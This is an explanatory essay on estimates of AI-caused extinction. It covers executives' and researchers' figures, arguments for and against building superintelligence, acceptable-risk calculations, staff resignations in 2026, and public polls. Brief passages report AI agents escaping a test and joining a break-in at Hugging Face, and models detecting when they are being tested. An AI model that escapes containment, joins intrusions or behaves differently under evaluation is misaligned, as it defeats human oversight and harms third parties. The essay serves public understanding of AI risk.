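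Musk and Altman both said they agreed with Amodei. According to OKdiario's *Sam Altman, CEO de OpenAI (41 años)*, Altman later explained that by slowing down he did not mean stopping.

A high figure also helps a company explain why it spends money on safety, and perhaps helps it hire researchers who worry about the risk and would rather work on it inside an AI company. It does not show how much the company should spend. Growiec and Prettner cite an estimate that people spent about $50 million on reducing catastrophic risks from AI in 2020, and billions on making AI more capable. Anyone who put the chance of disaster at 10 per cent would struggle to defend that ratio, although both sums have surely grown since.

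The most controversial use of these figures is to justify building the technology. There is a serious argument for citing a one in four chance of disaster in defence of a company helping to create that risk, although doing so seems strange.

### The argument for building anyway

The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Somebody will build superintelligence whether or not a careful company takes part.
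2. A careful company that takes part makes a catastrophe less likely.
3. So a careful company should build it.

Suppose other companies are certain to build superintelligence, and the risk of catastrophe is 30 per cent if a careful company stays out and 25 per cent if it joins them. Joining would reduce the risk by five percentage points, which would save 400 million lives on average in a world of eight billion people. On those assumptions, staying out would be hard to defend.

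But the others may not be certain to go ahead. Let q be the chance that they build it if the careful company stays out, and assume that somebody definitely builds it if the company joins. Staying out then carries a risk of q × 30 per cent, so joining is safer only if

q × 0.30 > 0.25, or q > 83 per cent.

The first premise therefore has to be almost certain unless the careful company would greatly reduce the risk. If the company could halve the risk, from 30 to 15 per cent, q would only have to be above 50 per cent.

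People usually defend the first premise by pointing to China. In an interview quoted by Axios, Vice President JD Vance said he didn't know whether the American government could pause AI development, because China might carry on and Americans would end up "enslaved" to Chinese-controlled AI. Competition with China is a real difficulty for any pause that covers only one country, but it is a weaker excuse for a race between American companies. Each company can say that the others will build superintelligence anyway, but together they make up most of the "somebody" in the first premise. After Amodei, Altman and Musk had all said publicly that the industry should slow down, it was harder for any of them to claim that the others gave him no choice.

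The premise also doesn't address timing. If the careful company's participation brings superintelligence forward by three years, researchers have three fewer years to work on alignment, even if somebody would have built it eventually.

There is some evidence for the second premise. After Amodei's essay, Altman said that OpenAI would also accept independent evaluators. Amodei probably wouldn't have had that influence if he ran a small research institute with no models of its own.

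But a company has influence only while it keeps up, and it can keep up with careless rivals only by moving nearly as fast as they do. Its presence also gives them another competitor to beat. Coxon, who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, wrote when he resigned that neither was acting responsibly. Good intentions also don't guarantee competence. In the summer of 2026, about 700 of OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test and took part in a break-in at Hugging Face, a library of AI models. Altman called it the first safety incident he had felt viscerally.

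Every company can also believe that it is the careful one. If four founders each start a laboratory because they don't trust the other three to develop the technology safely, they create a race even though they all wanted to prevent one.

Even if both premises are true, they justify building only what the company needs to make the outcome safer, which might be much less than the most powerful model it can train. A company that says it builds only because others will also has a reason to support laws that would stop everyone at once. In 2025, however, Altman told Congress that requiring government approval would be "disastrous" for American leadership in AI, according to the Future of Life Institute.

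Musk has given a more personal reason. In July 2025 he said that AI would most likely be good, but that if it wasn't, "I'd at least like to be alive to see it happen." That may be how he feels, but it doesn't give anyone else a reason to accept the risk.

### How much risk growth could justify

The argument so far concerns only the danger. Amodei's estimate of a 75 per cent chance of a very good future is a separate reason to build AI, because AI might make everyone far richer. Whether that benefit is worth a given risk depends on how much people value being richer.

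Suppose a planner who acts for everyone has to choose between carrying on without advanced AI and building it. Without it, people consume an amount c. With it, they consume a larger amount C if things go well, and they all die if things go badly, which happens with probability p. Let u(c) be the value of a life at consumption c, and count extinction as zero. Building is worthwhile only if

(1 − p) × u(C) > u(c), which means p < 1 − u(c)/u(C).

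If the richer life is twice as good as the present one, the planner should accept a risk of up to 50 per cent. If it is only 1 per cent better, the limit is about 1 per cent.

Economists often describe u with a number θ (theta), which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. With c as a multiple of the bare minimum a person needs to survive, the formula is

u(c) = (c^(1−θ) − 1) / (1 − θ), or ln c if θ = 1.

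When θ is 1, every doubling of consumption is worth the same. When θ is 2, each doubling is worth half as much as the one before, and the total value never exceeds 1, however rich people become.

The middle column of the table gives a simple example in which people now live at 100 times subsistence and AI would make them 100 times richer. The last column gives Growiec and Prettner's results. They assumed that consumption grows by 30 per cent a year with AI and 1.75 per cent without it, and that each year counts for 3 per cent less than the year before.

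| θ | Highest acceptable risk, simple example | Highest acceptable risk, Growiec and Prettner |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 80% | Anything short of certainty |
| 1 | 50% | 45% |
| 1.5 | 9% | 0.28% |
| 2 | 1% | 0.001% |

The Stanford economist Charles Jones had already studied this trade-off in *The AI Dilemma* (2024), where he asks under what conditions society should continue the rapid progress of AI and under what conditions it should stop. In a passage that Growiec and Prettner quote, he explains that when θ is above 1, "consumption gains have sharply diminishing returns and life becomes increasingly valuable". In that case, people who are already comfortable gain little from consuming more and lose a lot if they die.

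Growiec and Prettner prefer values of θ above 1, because most studies of individuals' attitudes to risk support this. At their central assumption of 1.5, Amodei's 25 per cent is about 90 times the highest acceptable probability. With θ at 1, it would be well within the limit. Two executives who agree on the probability of extinction and the growth AI would bring could therefore still make opposite decisions if they assumed different values of θ.

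The 0.28 per cent depends heavily on a less visible assumption, though. Growiec and Prettner's results imply that they set today's consumption at about 47,000 times subsistence. That number is plausible as a person's annual spending in dollars in a rich country, but not as a multiple of what anyone needs to stay alive. With θ at 1.5, people at that level already have more than 99 per cent of the highest value that life can reach, so even unlimited wealth could justify only a tiny risk. If today's consumption is 100 times subsistence and everything else stays the same, the highest acceptable risk rises from 0.28 to about 6 per cent. That is still far below 25 per cent, so their broader conclusion holds, but the 0.28 per cent figure is not reliable enough to quote as a safety standard.

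The calculation also leaves out longer lives. Jones considers that AI might cure diseases and reduce mortality. This would make a gamble on it more attractive, because extra years of life don't lose their value the way extra consumption does. Someone who expects to live another 40 years, and thinks AI would make it 80, should accept a risk of up to 50 per cent if she cares only about her own lifespan, whatever her θ. Humanity as a whole has more to lose, since extinction would also prevent every later generation from living.

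AI executives' attitudes to risk matter because a few people may decide for everyone. Growiec and Prettner suggest that the heads of leading AI companies have an exceptionally low aversion to existential risk, judging by their careers and public statements. Musk's remark about wanting to be there to see it fits that description.

Developers could also delay building AI, rather than build it now or never. On Growiec and Prettner's assumptions, with θ at 1, the planner would accept a 45 per cent risk if the only alternative were never to build. But if the risk is 25 per cent today and safety research would reduce it over time, the same equations imply that it is worth waiting one year to lower the risk by about two-thirds of a percentage point, or ten years to lower it to below about 18 per cent. So even a planner who is very keen on growth should accept a delay that makes AI moderately safer.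 This is probably the most useful result for executives who say they want to slow down without stopping.

Growiec and Prettner also calculate that, with θ at 1, the planner would be willing to give up 87.5 per cent of consumption every year, forever, to remove a 10 per cent chance of immediate extinction. The sacrifice is smaller than it sounds, because in an economy that grows by 30 per cent a year it is equivalent to reaching each level of wealth about seven years late. The result depends on that growth happening, and nobody could spend seven-eighths of today's economy on alignment research. Still, it suggests that a company expecting both explosive growth and a 10 per cent risk should be willing to spend an enormous amount on safety.

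### Limits for reactors and aircraft

Regulators of other dangerous technologies set numerical limits. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses a benchmark of one core-damaging accident per 10,000 years of a reactor's operation. American and European aviation authorities expect any single failure that could destroy an airliner to occur less than about once per billion flight hours.

A 10 per cent chance of catastrophe in a decade is about 1.05 per cent a year, roughly a hundred times the reactor benchmark. The catastrophe would also be far worse than core damage, which need not kill anybody, as Three Mile Island showed. Regulators generally require lower probabilities for worse accidents. If the ranges that Amodei and Musk have given refer to something like extinction, they far exceed what the standards of either industry would allow.

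Applying such a limit to AI would be much harder than stating one. A nuclear engineer can combine recorded failure rates for pumps, valves and power supplies, but AI developers have no such records for alignment, which also makes a Compton constant hard to calculate. The burden of proof would therefore matter more than the number. If a government required developers to prove that the annual risk of extinction was below one in a million, no honest company could comply, and the rule would amount to a ban. If critics instead had to prove that the risk was higher, they couldn't do so either, and the rule would have no effect.

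### What company documents say

AI companies normally describe risk in words rather than numbers in official documents. Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5, which reports on the model's tests and safeguards, uses ratings such as "low". Readers who remember the chief executive's estimate of 25 per cent may suspect that either he or the company is lying.

Both statements could be sincere, because they describe different things. A system card covers one model, with its present abilities and safeguards. Amodei's figure covers the future of AI in general, including other companies' systems and systems that nobody has built. A person can consistently think that this year's model is unlikely to cause a catastrophe and that a much more capable successor might.

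Even a series of equally safe models could add up to a large risk. Suppose each new model from any company has a one in a thousand chance of causing a catastrophe, which many people would call low. If the industry releases a hundred such models in a decade and the risks are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is

1 − 0.999^100 ≈ 0.095, or about 9.5 per cent.

This is why "low" is not precise enough for a danger of this size. One in a thousand and one in a million are both low, but a hundred models at one in a million each would carry a total risk of only 0.01 per cent. Companies may be right that they can't calculate the probability, but they could at least say whether "low" means one in a thousand or one in a million.

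Some company documents also describe the wider danger. In November 2025 OpenAI wrote that it treats the risks of superintelligent systems as "potentially catastrophic", and that nobody should deploy such systems without being able to align and control them. This condition may be a better basis for holding a company to account than a probability estimate, because outsiders can ask what evidence OpenAI would accept that it can control a system but can ask very little about a gut feeling of 25 per cent.

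### Whether the figures are marketing

Many people suspect that executives talk about extinction to make their products sound powerful. Shendruk thinks that a percentage makes a wild claim sound scientific and authoritative, and that the figures distract from what is really happening. Others suspect the companies of wanting rules that only large companies could afford to follow. Altman alluded to this suspicion in July 2026, when he said that AI development might have to slow down, but that the challenge was to do it without the appearance of regulatory capture or collusion between laboratories.

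Most heads of large technology companies play down the risk of extinction from AI, which suggests that warning of it is not good advertising. Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which has sold more hardware for AI than any other company, told the New Yorker in 2023 that he had never worried about the technology and compared it to a microwave oven. Satya Nadella of Microsoft told WIRED the same year that he was "not at all worried" about human-level AI arriving. Mark Zuckerberg has described deception by AI as one of the "longer-term theoretical risks", and LeCun called the existential threat "complete B.S." while he was at Meta. At a summit in Paris in 2025, Pichai said that the biggest risk could be missing out.

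The comparison isn't perfect, because these companies make most of their money from advertising, software or chips, and public fear could hurt businesses that have nothing to do with superintelligence. A young company that sells only AI might gain more from seeming to control the future. But playing down the risk is also good for business, and people who dismiss Amodei's 25 per cent because he has something to sell should be equally sceptical of Huang.

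Some of the warnings also predate the products. Musk called AI humanity's biggest existential threat in 2014, and Altman said in 2015, before OpenAI existed, that AI would probably lead to the end of the world. Altman's tone became more cheerful as his company grew, and by 2025 he was writing that living through the arrival of superintelligence would feel "impressive but manageable". If he had invented the danger to attract customers, he probably wouldn't have dropped the subject while gaining hundreds of millions of them. He may have changed his mind, or he may have learned that investors and politicians prefer good news, so his public statements are a poor guide to what he thinks the risk is.

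Coxon's resignation post, reproduced in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), suggests that executives understate their fears. He wrote that the warnings were not a marketing stunt and that many executives and senior researchers tone down their language in the press to sound sensible. This is one former employee's account, but he had worked at two of the companies and had just given up his job.

Actions that require a sacrifice would be more convincing than statements. In *Sam Altman addresses AI doomsday fears in new interview*, Shontell (2026) reports that Altman would have no problem standing up to his investors if OpenAI had to pause or stop, and that, because of safety concerns, OpenAI won't sell shares to the public before 2027. OpenAI has also paused the training of its most powerful models until it can make a case that continuing is safe. The pause is fairly good evidence of sincerity,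 since the company loses time against its rivals. The delayed share sale is weaker evidence because it may have had a financial motive. The New York Times had reported in June, while shares in Musk's SpaceX were falling after their stock-market debut, that OpenAI was considering waiting until 2027.

A share prospectus could provide another test, because investors can sue a company that misleads them about serious risks. In September 2026 people familiar with Anthropic's plans told Reuters that the company would begin marketing its shares in mid-October at the earliest. If a chief executive says there is a 25 per cent chance of things going really badly, and his company's prospectus lists only competition and lawsuits as risks, investors could fairly ask which to believe. A prospectus that did warn of extinction would be weaker evidence, because lawyers often list remote dangers simply to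 protect the company.

Amodei and Musk probably believe that the risk is serious. They have expressed concern for years, while most of their peers have found it more profitable to be reassuring. But a sincere belief can also be commercially useful, and even sincere estimates can be inaccurate.

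## How staff at AI companies receive the figures

These executives' employees have their own estimates, and a resignation at Anthropic in September 2026 made some of them public.

### The posts of September 2026

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old mathematician, resigned from Anthropic on Tuesday 8 September. He had spent three years working on pretraining, in which a model learns from an enormous amount of text, first at OpenAI and then for four months at Anthropic. He wrote on X that neither company was acting responsibly and that the people building AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

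Coxon was describing other people's beliefs, and he didn't say how likely they thought extinction was. Someone who puts the chance at 1 per cent and someone who puts it at 50 per cent might both agree that AI "could" kill everyone by 2030.

Hubinger replied within a day, in a post quoted in Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). He wrote that "Jacob is correct here" and added, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." He believed that Anthropic was trying its best, but said it did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence and was "not clearly on track to".

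He then clarified in a post that he thought "the risk from present models is low" but was worried about superintelligence arising from recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. HuffPost Greece's *Πάνω από 10% η πιθανότητα η ΑΙ να «σκοτώσει όλους τους ανθρώπους»* reproduces the post. IBTimes Australia's *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us* reports that Coxon made the same distinction on CNN, saying that "right now there's no risk of extinction".

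Hubinger referred readers to Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026), which rates severe, widespread and undetected misalignment as "very unlikely" in the models it covers. One limit the report lists for that assessment is that a model's abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as developers make it larger. Anthropic had become less confident in its rating, according to TRT Haber's Turkish news report *Anthropic araştırmacısı*.

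Two more Anthropic safety researchers supported Coxon. Joe Benton called Coxon's account "broadly accurate" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*). Samuel Marks wrote that AI developers believe their technology could cause extinction or something similarly bad, possibly within a few years. Marks said he was posting in a personal capacity (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*).

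*'Gambling with our lives'* (Huamani, 2026) reports that neither company immediately answered a request for comment from the Associated Press, and TRT Haber reports that Anthropic declined to discuss its employees' posts. Anthropic had recently promised to "prioritize safety over speed when the two are in tension". Four days after the resignation, Amodei published his essay calling for a slower pace. ABC11's *What are the top threats posed by AI* (2026) quotes him on "serious" risks, along with a post in which Altman acknowledged that AI could go "very badly". In these quotes, neither man confirms or disputes Hubinger's number.

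### Whose 10 per cent it is

The figure is Hubinger's personal estimate, as Financial Express told its readers plainly. Coxon did not give it, and Anthropic has not adopted it.

Several outlets got this wrong in the parts of an article that people are most likely to read. The headline of Chen (2026), *10% Chance AI Kills Us by 2030, Warns Jacob Coxon*, gives the wrong speaker and deadline, although the article has both right. The summary at the top of the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* attributes the estimate to "researchers", plural, and moves the deadline to "this decade", although the article is again correct.

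*Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’* (Maxwell, 2026) omits "more than" from Hubinger's figure of more than 10 per cent, and so presents a minimum as an estimate. Hubinger's post is consistent with his believing the probability is 11 per cent or 60 per cent. The article's summary also adds that the 10 per cent applies "without proper safeguards", a condition that Hubinger's reply to Coxon does not contain.

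The writer Cal Newport treats Hubinger and Marks as "representatives" of Anthropic announcing the company's beliefs. Newport has a point about part of Hubinger's reply. Hubinger, who is the person at Anthropic best placed to know about any plan for superintelligence, wrote "we" when he said that there was no such plan and that AI could kill all humans. But he switched to "I personally" when he gave the number.

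### How one figure supports opposite choices

Coxon and Hubinger both think AI could kill everyone, yet Coxon left the industry and Hubinger still leads a team at Anthropic. Both choices can be consistent with that belief, because whether a worried employee should stay depends on how much her own work changes the risk, which she can't infer from an estimate of the total risk.

Suppose two researchers at the same company both put the chance of extinction at 10 per cent. The first works on alignment. She thinks that her work lowers the risk by 0.002 percentage points, and that whoever replaced her would lower it by 0.0015. By staying, she reduces the risk by the difference, 0.0005 points, which in a world of eight billion people saves

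8,000,000,000 × 0.000005 = 40,000 lives on average.

The second researcher makes models more capable. He thinks this work brings superintelligence closer before anyone knows how to align it, and that he raises the risk by 0.0005 percentage points more than his replacement would. On that estimate, leaving would save the same 40,000 lives, and neither his calculation nor the first researcher's uses the 10 per cent figure.

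Coxon worked on making models more capable and Hubinger works on aligning them, so the example may explain part of the difference between them, but not all of it. Alignment research also helps a company sell its models and compete, and a capabilities researcher who stays might persuade colleagues to be more careful. Nobody can measure effects this small, so employees must rely on general arguments about whether working at a leading company makes things better or worse.

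### The case for leaving

Coxon's main objection was to the race between companies. He wrote that people at Anthropic understood the stakes but were "locked in a race to get there first", because they believed nobody else would act responsibly. He told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety to stay ahead, but he expected that it would, because "if you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners". He also thought that fear of OpenAI and of China was sometimes excessive and helped people justify continuing.

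This is a good criticism of how companies make such decisions. A company that wants to continue has an obvious interest in believing its rivals are worse, and its employees hear mostly from each other.

He also objected to who was deciding, writing that entering the race was "a hubristic gamble that should not be launched from a private company's Slack" (its internal messaging system). Even excellent safety research would not resolve that objection, because it would not give the public a say.

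Coxon left two months before he would have received any of his Anthropic shares. That is fairly strong evidence that he meant what he wrote, though he still owns shares in OpenAI. Even so, his description of his colleagues could be mistaken.

One resignation does little to slow a company that can hire a replacement, so its effect depends largely on what other people do. Coxon asked researchers whether they should put their heads down because "it's happening anyway", or "take this moment to call for different conditions". Nolan describes this as a call for employees to follow Coxon's lead. But they could call for different conditions without resigning, and a company might find it harder to ignore a hundred employees who stay and object than one who leaves. Coxon suggested a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities.

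Earlier resignations had varied motives. When Leike left OpenAI in May 2024, he wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He then joined Anthropic, so he evidently objected to OpenAI but still thought alignment research inside an AI company was worth doing. Mrinank Sharma, who left Anthropic in February 2026, described constant "pressures to set aside what matters most" and planned to study poetry, according to Tech Brew (2026). The same week, Zoë Hitzig resigned from OpenAI because it was introducing advertisements in ChatGPT. She was concerned about what a company might do with people's private conversations, so not every public resignation is evidence of concern about extinction.

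### The case for staying

Hubinger's reply to Coxon doesn't explain why he stays. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, infers that Hubinger accepts the argument Coxon rejected, that a company which stops building will leave the technology to whoever worries least. Marks similarly wrote that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors. He also wrote that researchers have only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior".

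Amodei defended the strategy at length in October 2026, in a reply to the critic Nathan Calvin reprinted in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026). He calls it a "race to the top", in which Anthropic shows that a company can build AI responsibly and so raises the standard that others have to meet. He says this works far better if the company is "at the frontier". As evidence that Anthropic makes real sacrifices, he cites its strict safeguards against biological weapons and its support for SB 53, a California AI law, at a time when regulation was unpopular.

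Calvin had cited deals for $500 billion of computing power and Anthropic's decision to drop its commitment to slow down or stop on its own if it could not show the risks were under control. Amodei replied that the computing deals were ordinary business and that the company needed flexibility. He accepted that some of Calvin's other examples were mistakes.

Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, agrees that Anthropic has made expensive sacrifices, but thinks a company can be the best one available and still not be good enough. Amodei's list shows that Anthropic behaves better than it has to. An employee who thinks there is a 10 per cent chance of extinction could accept everything on it and still need to know whether the industry as a whole is safer because Anthropic takes part.

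Alberto, who writes the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, describes two groups of staff at AI companies. Some would rather be doing anything else, but stay because they believe AI will kill everyone without them. Others are building superhuman AI because "there is nothing they'd rather be doing", and they expect it to save people. An outsider can't tell which group someone belongs to just from knowing that they work at an AI company.

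### People who think the figure is wrong

Coxon's posts suggest that many staff at AI companies are less worried than he is. According to CBS News, he wrote that many people at OpenAI "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". That is hard to reconcile with his broader claim about what "the people building AI" earnestly believe, unless he meant only some of them.

Executives at both companies have said there is reason for optimism because more powerful models also seem better at doing what users intend. Nolan points out that a powerful model's failures can also be more serious. If a new model misbehaves half as often but does three times as much damage each time, the expected damage rises by half. The trend would be reassuring only if the frequency of failures fell faster than their severity rose.

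Sauvik Das, a Carnegie Mellon University professor who studies AI and cybersecurity and works for neither company, is sceptical. "I haven't yet seen a compelling argument of how it could materially happen", he told ABC News. He thinks shortages of computing power and good data will prevent AI from improving itself beyond human control. These shortages may not last, so they are a better reason for a low estimate for the next decade than for the century. Das considers it more plausible that somebody will use AI to make a biological weapon.

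Others think 10 per cent is far too low. Kokotajlo, whose own figure is 70 per cent, wrote in 2023 that people who put "AI doom" below about 20 per cent were being "very unreasonable".

### Letters from staff

In 2024, current and former OpenAI employees issued the "right to warn" letter. The OECD's *OpenAI Employees Warn of Existential AI Risk and Demand Safety Oversight* lists demands for more transparency, whistleblower protection and regulatory safeguards. These demands are sensible even if the risk of extinction is very small, because a company can also hide ordinary dangers.

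The OECD page, which has an AI-written summary, covers both open letters and interviews, and gives the group's estimate as up to a 70 per cent chance of catastrophe. Kokotajlo had given the same number as his own estimate, so the summary may well have attributed one person's opinion to the group. It isn't good evidence that the letter's signatories agreed on 70 per cent or any other figure.

A much larger group signed "Pacing the Frontier" in July 2026, after OpenAI's models escaped from a test. CBS News counts more than 1,300 employees of AI companies, and Lichtenberg says they include Anthropic co-founders and OpenAI's chief scientist. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The Los Angeles Times describes this as urging the government to coordinate a global slowdown,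 but the quoted request is only for the means of slowing down, which governments might decide not to use.

That request contains no probability. People with very different estimates could sign it, as they could the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement, so the signatures don't show how high the signatories think the risk is.

### How many staff agree

Marks wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are", but he gave no figures to support this. If this is true, senior people may be more worried because they know more. Another likely explanation at Anthropic is that the earliest employees, many of whom are now senior, may have been worried before they arrived. Former OpenAI employees founded the company in 2021 and have always presented it as the more safety-minded laboratory.

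Coxon told WIRED that his colleagues had a "consensus" that the next year or two would be "crunch time for humanity". He had worked at the company for four months, and people who share a worry tend to seek each other out, so he may have overestimated how widely his colleagues agreed. He, Hubinger, Marks and Benton are only four people, and employees who think the risk is negligible have little reason to join a conversation about resigning over it.

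AI Impacts' surveys probably under-represent staff at the leading companies, so they don't show reliably what those staff think. The companies could find out within a week by putting the same question, with a stated outcome and deadline, to a random sample of employees at each company. The answers would have to be anonymous, since staff may not want their managers or future investors to know them. Reporting safety researchers' answers separately from engineers' would also help.

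Even a perfect survey would measure only what staff believe. They work with unreleased models weeks before the public sees them, as Axios notes, and see early training data on future ones months ahead. That should make them better than outsiders at judging how quickly AI is improving. It helps much less in judging whether a far more capable system would turn against people, or whether anyone could stop it, because staff haven't seen such a system either.

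### Getting used to the numbers

Some readers of Coxon's post could not believe that AI researchers really think AI might kill everyone. Goedecke, in *They really do think AI might kill everyone*, mentions the argument that anyone who believed this would be bombing data centres instead of posting on Twitter. He replies that many researchers do believe it, and that people have been writing about the idea since the mid-2000s. The lack of bombings is also weak evidence that researchers are insincere, because a person can fear a technology and still think that violence is wrong and would make things worse.

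It is still strange to hear people discuss the possible death of everyone they know so matter-of-factly. They do so partly because AI researchers work with probabilities every day. If one of them uses 10 per cent as shorthand for great uncertainty, as Axios suggests, a colleague who has heard the arguments can understand what the figure means.

On the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares write that many people in Silicon Valley trade p(doom) numbers "a bit like baseball cards", and that the habit makes them lose sight of what the numbers mean. They think even a 5 per cent chance of killing every human being should cause extreme alarm and would more than justify shutting down the whole field.

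They offer this as an impression, and calm speech is weak evidence for it. Surgeons discuss death rates calmly and still take great care when they operate. But people can get used to alarming things at work, and familiarity doesn't make those things less serious. Coxon told Axios that models detecting when people are testing them was once science fiction and is now "just a daily fact of working with these AIs".

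A company could check whether its staff still take the numbers seriously by looking at whether their plans change when their estimates do. If a team leader raises their estimate from 5 to 20 per cent after a bad test result but asks for neither a delay nor more safety staff, they may no longer take the number seriously.

Yudkowsky and Soares also worry that a single number encourages fatalism. Two engineers might both say 50 per cent, one because he thinks nobody can prevent a catastrophe and the other because she thinks people could prevent it but won't. If most of their colleagues agree with her but assume that everyone else agrees with him, they may all give up on a disaster they could have stopped. Yudkowsky and Soares would prefer several probabilities, one for each way society might respond. An engineer could then say "50 per cent if the companies carry on, 5 per cent if governments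 enforce a pause", and her colleagues would know that she thinks a pause would help.

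## How the public hears the figures, and ways of stating them better

Most people who read about Hubinger's estimate had no colleague who could explain what he meant. Axios compared hearing such a figure to being told by Boeing's head of safety, just before takeoff, that the next generation of aircraft has a one in ten chance of ending in catastrophe and that Boeing still doesn't know how to make it safe. A figure like that from an aircraft maker sounds like the result of an inspection, whereas researchers in an AI laboratory can say 10 per cent to mean "we really don't know".

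### What the aircraft comparison gets right and wrong

The comparison is right about responsibility. Someone in charge of safety is saying that her company's future product might kill people who never agreed to the risk, and the company is still building it. An AI researcher could object that her figure is a guess made in ignorance, whereas an aircraft engineer's would come from tests. But regulators would also refuse to let a new Boeing model fly if the company told them that it had no idea whether the aircraft would crash and had said 10 per cent for want of a better estimate.

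The comparison misleads people about how firm the number is. Two inspectors who examine the same wing should reach similar conclusions, but one AI specialist may say 1 per cent and another may say 70 per cent. People who mistake a researcher's 10 per cent for a measurement may also think something terrible has happened if she says 20 per cent next year, even though she may only have changed her mind.

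Flights are also repeated, so their crash rate can be observed. An airline with 500 flights a day and a one in ten chance of a crash on each would expect to lose 50 aircraft a day, and anyone would notice. Human extinction could happen only once, so there would be no such record to check an estimate against.

The words "next generation" also matter, because Hubinger thought the risk from present models was low. Deleting a chatbot because of his post is like getting off a sound aircraft because you dislike the plans for its successor. Deleting it also wouldn't protect you. A passenger can refuse to board a dangerous aircraft, but a superintelligent system could kill people who had never used it, so they could protect themselves only by getting companies to build it safely or not at all.

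### How the press and politicians reacted

Coxon's resignation post had more than 110 million views within days. According to Axios, many people treated Hubinger's reply as either a terrible public relations mistake or deliberate fear marketing, weeks before a share sale that could value Anthropic at $2 trillion. Both interpretations are about why he gave the number and don't help a reader decide whether it was roughly right.

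People changed the figures as they repeated them, sometimes making them less frightening. An Axios explainer reported that AI researchers had acknowledged a "non-zero chance" of AI killing off humanity in the next decade. That is true, but a one-in-a-billion chance is also non-zero, and Hubinger had said more than one in ten.

Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute told TVW, a public affairs channel in Washington State, that the median view among researchers surveyed by AI Impacts was "something like a 10% chance that this technology kills us all" if people go on developing it. The survey question covered permanent and severe disempowerment as well as extinction, so some researchers may have been thinking of a future in which people survive. Scher also added the condition that people go on developing the technology. He was summarising a long question for television, and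 most viewers couldn't have known that he had narrowed the outcome.

Politicians responded to the warnings in very different ways. Senator Bernie Sanders, who had already asked AI companies in August to pause, introduced a bill to ban the development of superintelligence until a federal regulator has set safety rules, according to the Los Angeles Times. On 15 September he and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump, headlined the same Washington forum on controlling AI. Trump himself called the fears a hoax, according to *Rośnie strach przed sztuczną inteligencją*, a Polish news report from Interia.

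California passed laws that set up a framework for independent organisations to check AI systems and a register of AI auditors. These auditors are also useful against dangers smaller than catastrophe.

The Los Angeles Times also gave the optimists' reply that people prevented most predicted disasters, such as the Y2K computer bug, by noticing the problem and fixing it. This helps readers more than a rival percentage would, because they can ask whether people would have time to fix a misaligned superintelligence. Carlsmith's reviewers also disagreed most about that question.

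### What Americans believe

American polls in 2026 give very different impressions of how many people worry about extinction from AI. YouGov (2026) asked about it in the spring. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, describes a poll by the magazine The Argument from the start of the summer. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) reports a poll for Politico from less than a week after Hubinger's post. Quinnipiac University Poll published *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) at the end of September.

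| Poll | Dates in 2026 | Sample | Subject of the question | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov | 31 March–2 April | 1,099 adult citizens | AI "will cause the end of the human race on Earth" | 18% very concerned, 27% somewhat concerned |
| The Argument | 29 May–3 June | 3,008 registered voters | Human extinction because of AI | 27% say it is likely |
| Politico | 13–15 September | 2,064 adults | AI destroying humanity | 17% almost certain, 20% significant risk, 26% moderate risk |
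| Quinnipiac University Poll | Published 30 September | Adults | Future AI "could potentially threaten human survival" | 38% very concerned, 35% somewhat concerned |

The share of people who are worried is 27, 45, 63 or 73 per cent, depending on the poll. Events between March and September may explain some of the difference, but the wording probably explains much of it. Someone who, like Hubinger, puts the risk a little above 10 per cent would not call extinction likely, so The Argument would count her as unworried, though she would very probably tell Quinnipiac that she was concerned.

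"Concerned" is also ambiguous. A person can be very concerned because she thinks extinction is likely, or because she thinks it is unlikely but would be terrible. A poll that counts both as concern can't show how likely the public thinks extinction is.

The Politico answers are closer to probabilities, and 17 per cent of Americans chose "almost certainly". In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, at most about 5 per cent of AI researchers put the chance above 70 per cent. Those Americans may be much more pessimistic than nearly all researchers, or they may use "almost certainly" loosely in an online survey.

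Journalists then summarised the same poll in different ways. Common Dreams ran the headline *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity*, but its article quotes Politico as writing that 63 per cent "say AI could destroy humanity one day". The 63 per cent is everyone who chose at least a moderate risk. Interia reports that another 15 per cent chose a very small risk and 7 per cent none at all. People who see a very small risk also think that AI could destroy humanity, so on a literal reading the share is 78 per cent. Counting only those who see at least a significant risk would give 37 per cent.

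People find AI much less frightening when they have to compare it with other dangers. In a survey of several Western countries, YouGov asked people to pick the three most likely causes of human extinction from a list. Depending on the country, 9 to 16 per cent chose robots or AI, and 53 to 65 per cent chose nuclear war. AI researchers also gave the worst outcome a lower average probability when they had to divide 100 per cent among good and bad outcomes.

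Like the researchers, the public may give a higher answer to a more specific question. In March 2026, 41 per cent of Americans told YouGov they were concerned that "a technology" would end the human race, compared with the 45 per cent who were concerned about AI a little later. Since AI is a technology, the first figure should be at least as high as the second. But a gap of four points between two separate polls could easily be chance.

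### Whether people care more than they did

Fear of extinction from AI was common before the warnings of 2026. In May 2023, Reuters' *AI threatens humanity's future, 61% of Americans say* reported that 61 per cent of Americans thought AI could threaten civilisation. That is close to Politico's 63 per cent, but the questions differ too much to show that opinion was unchanged.

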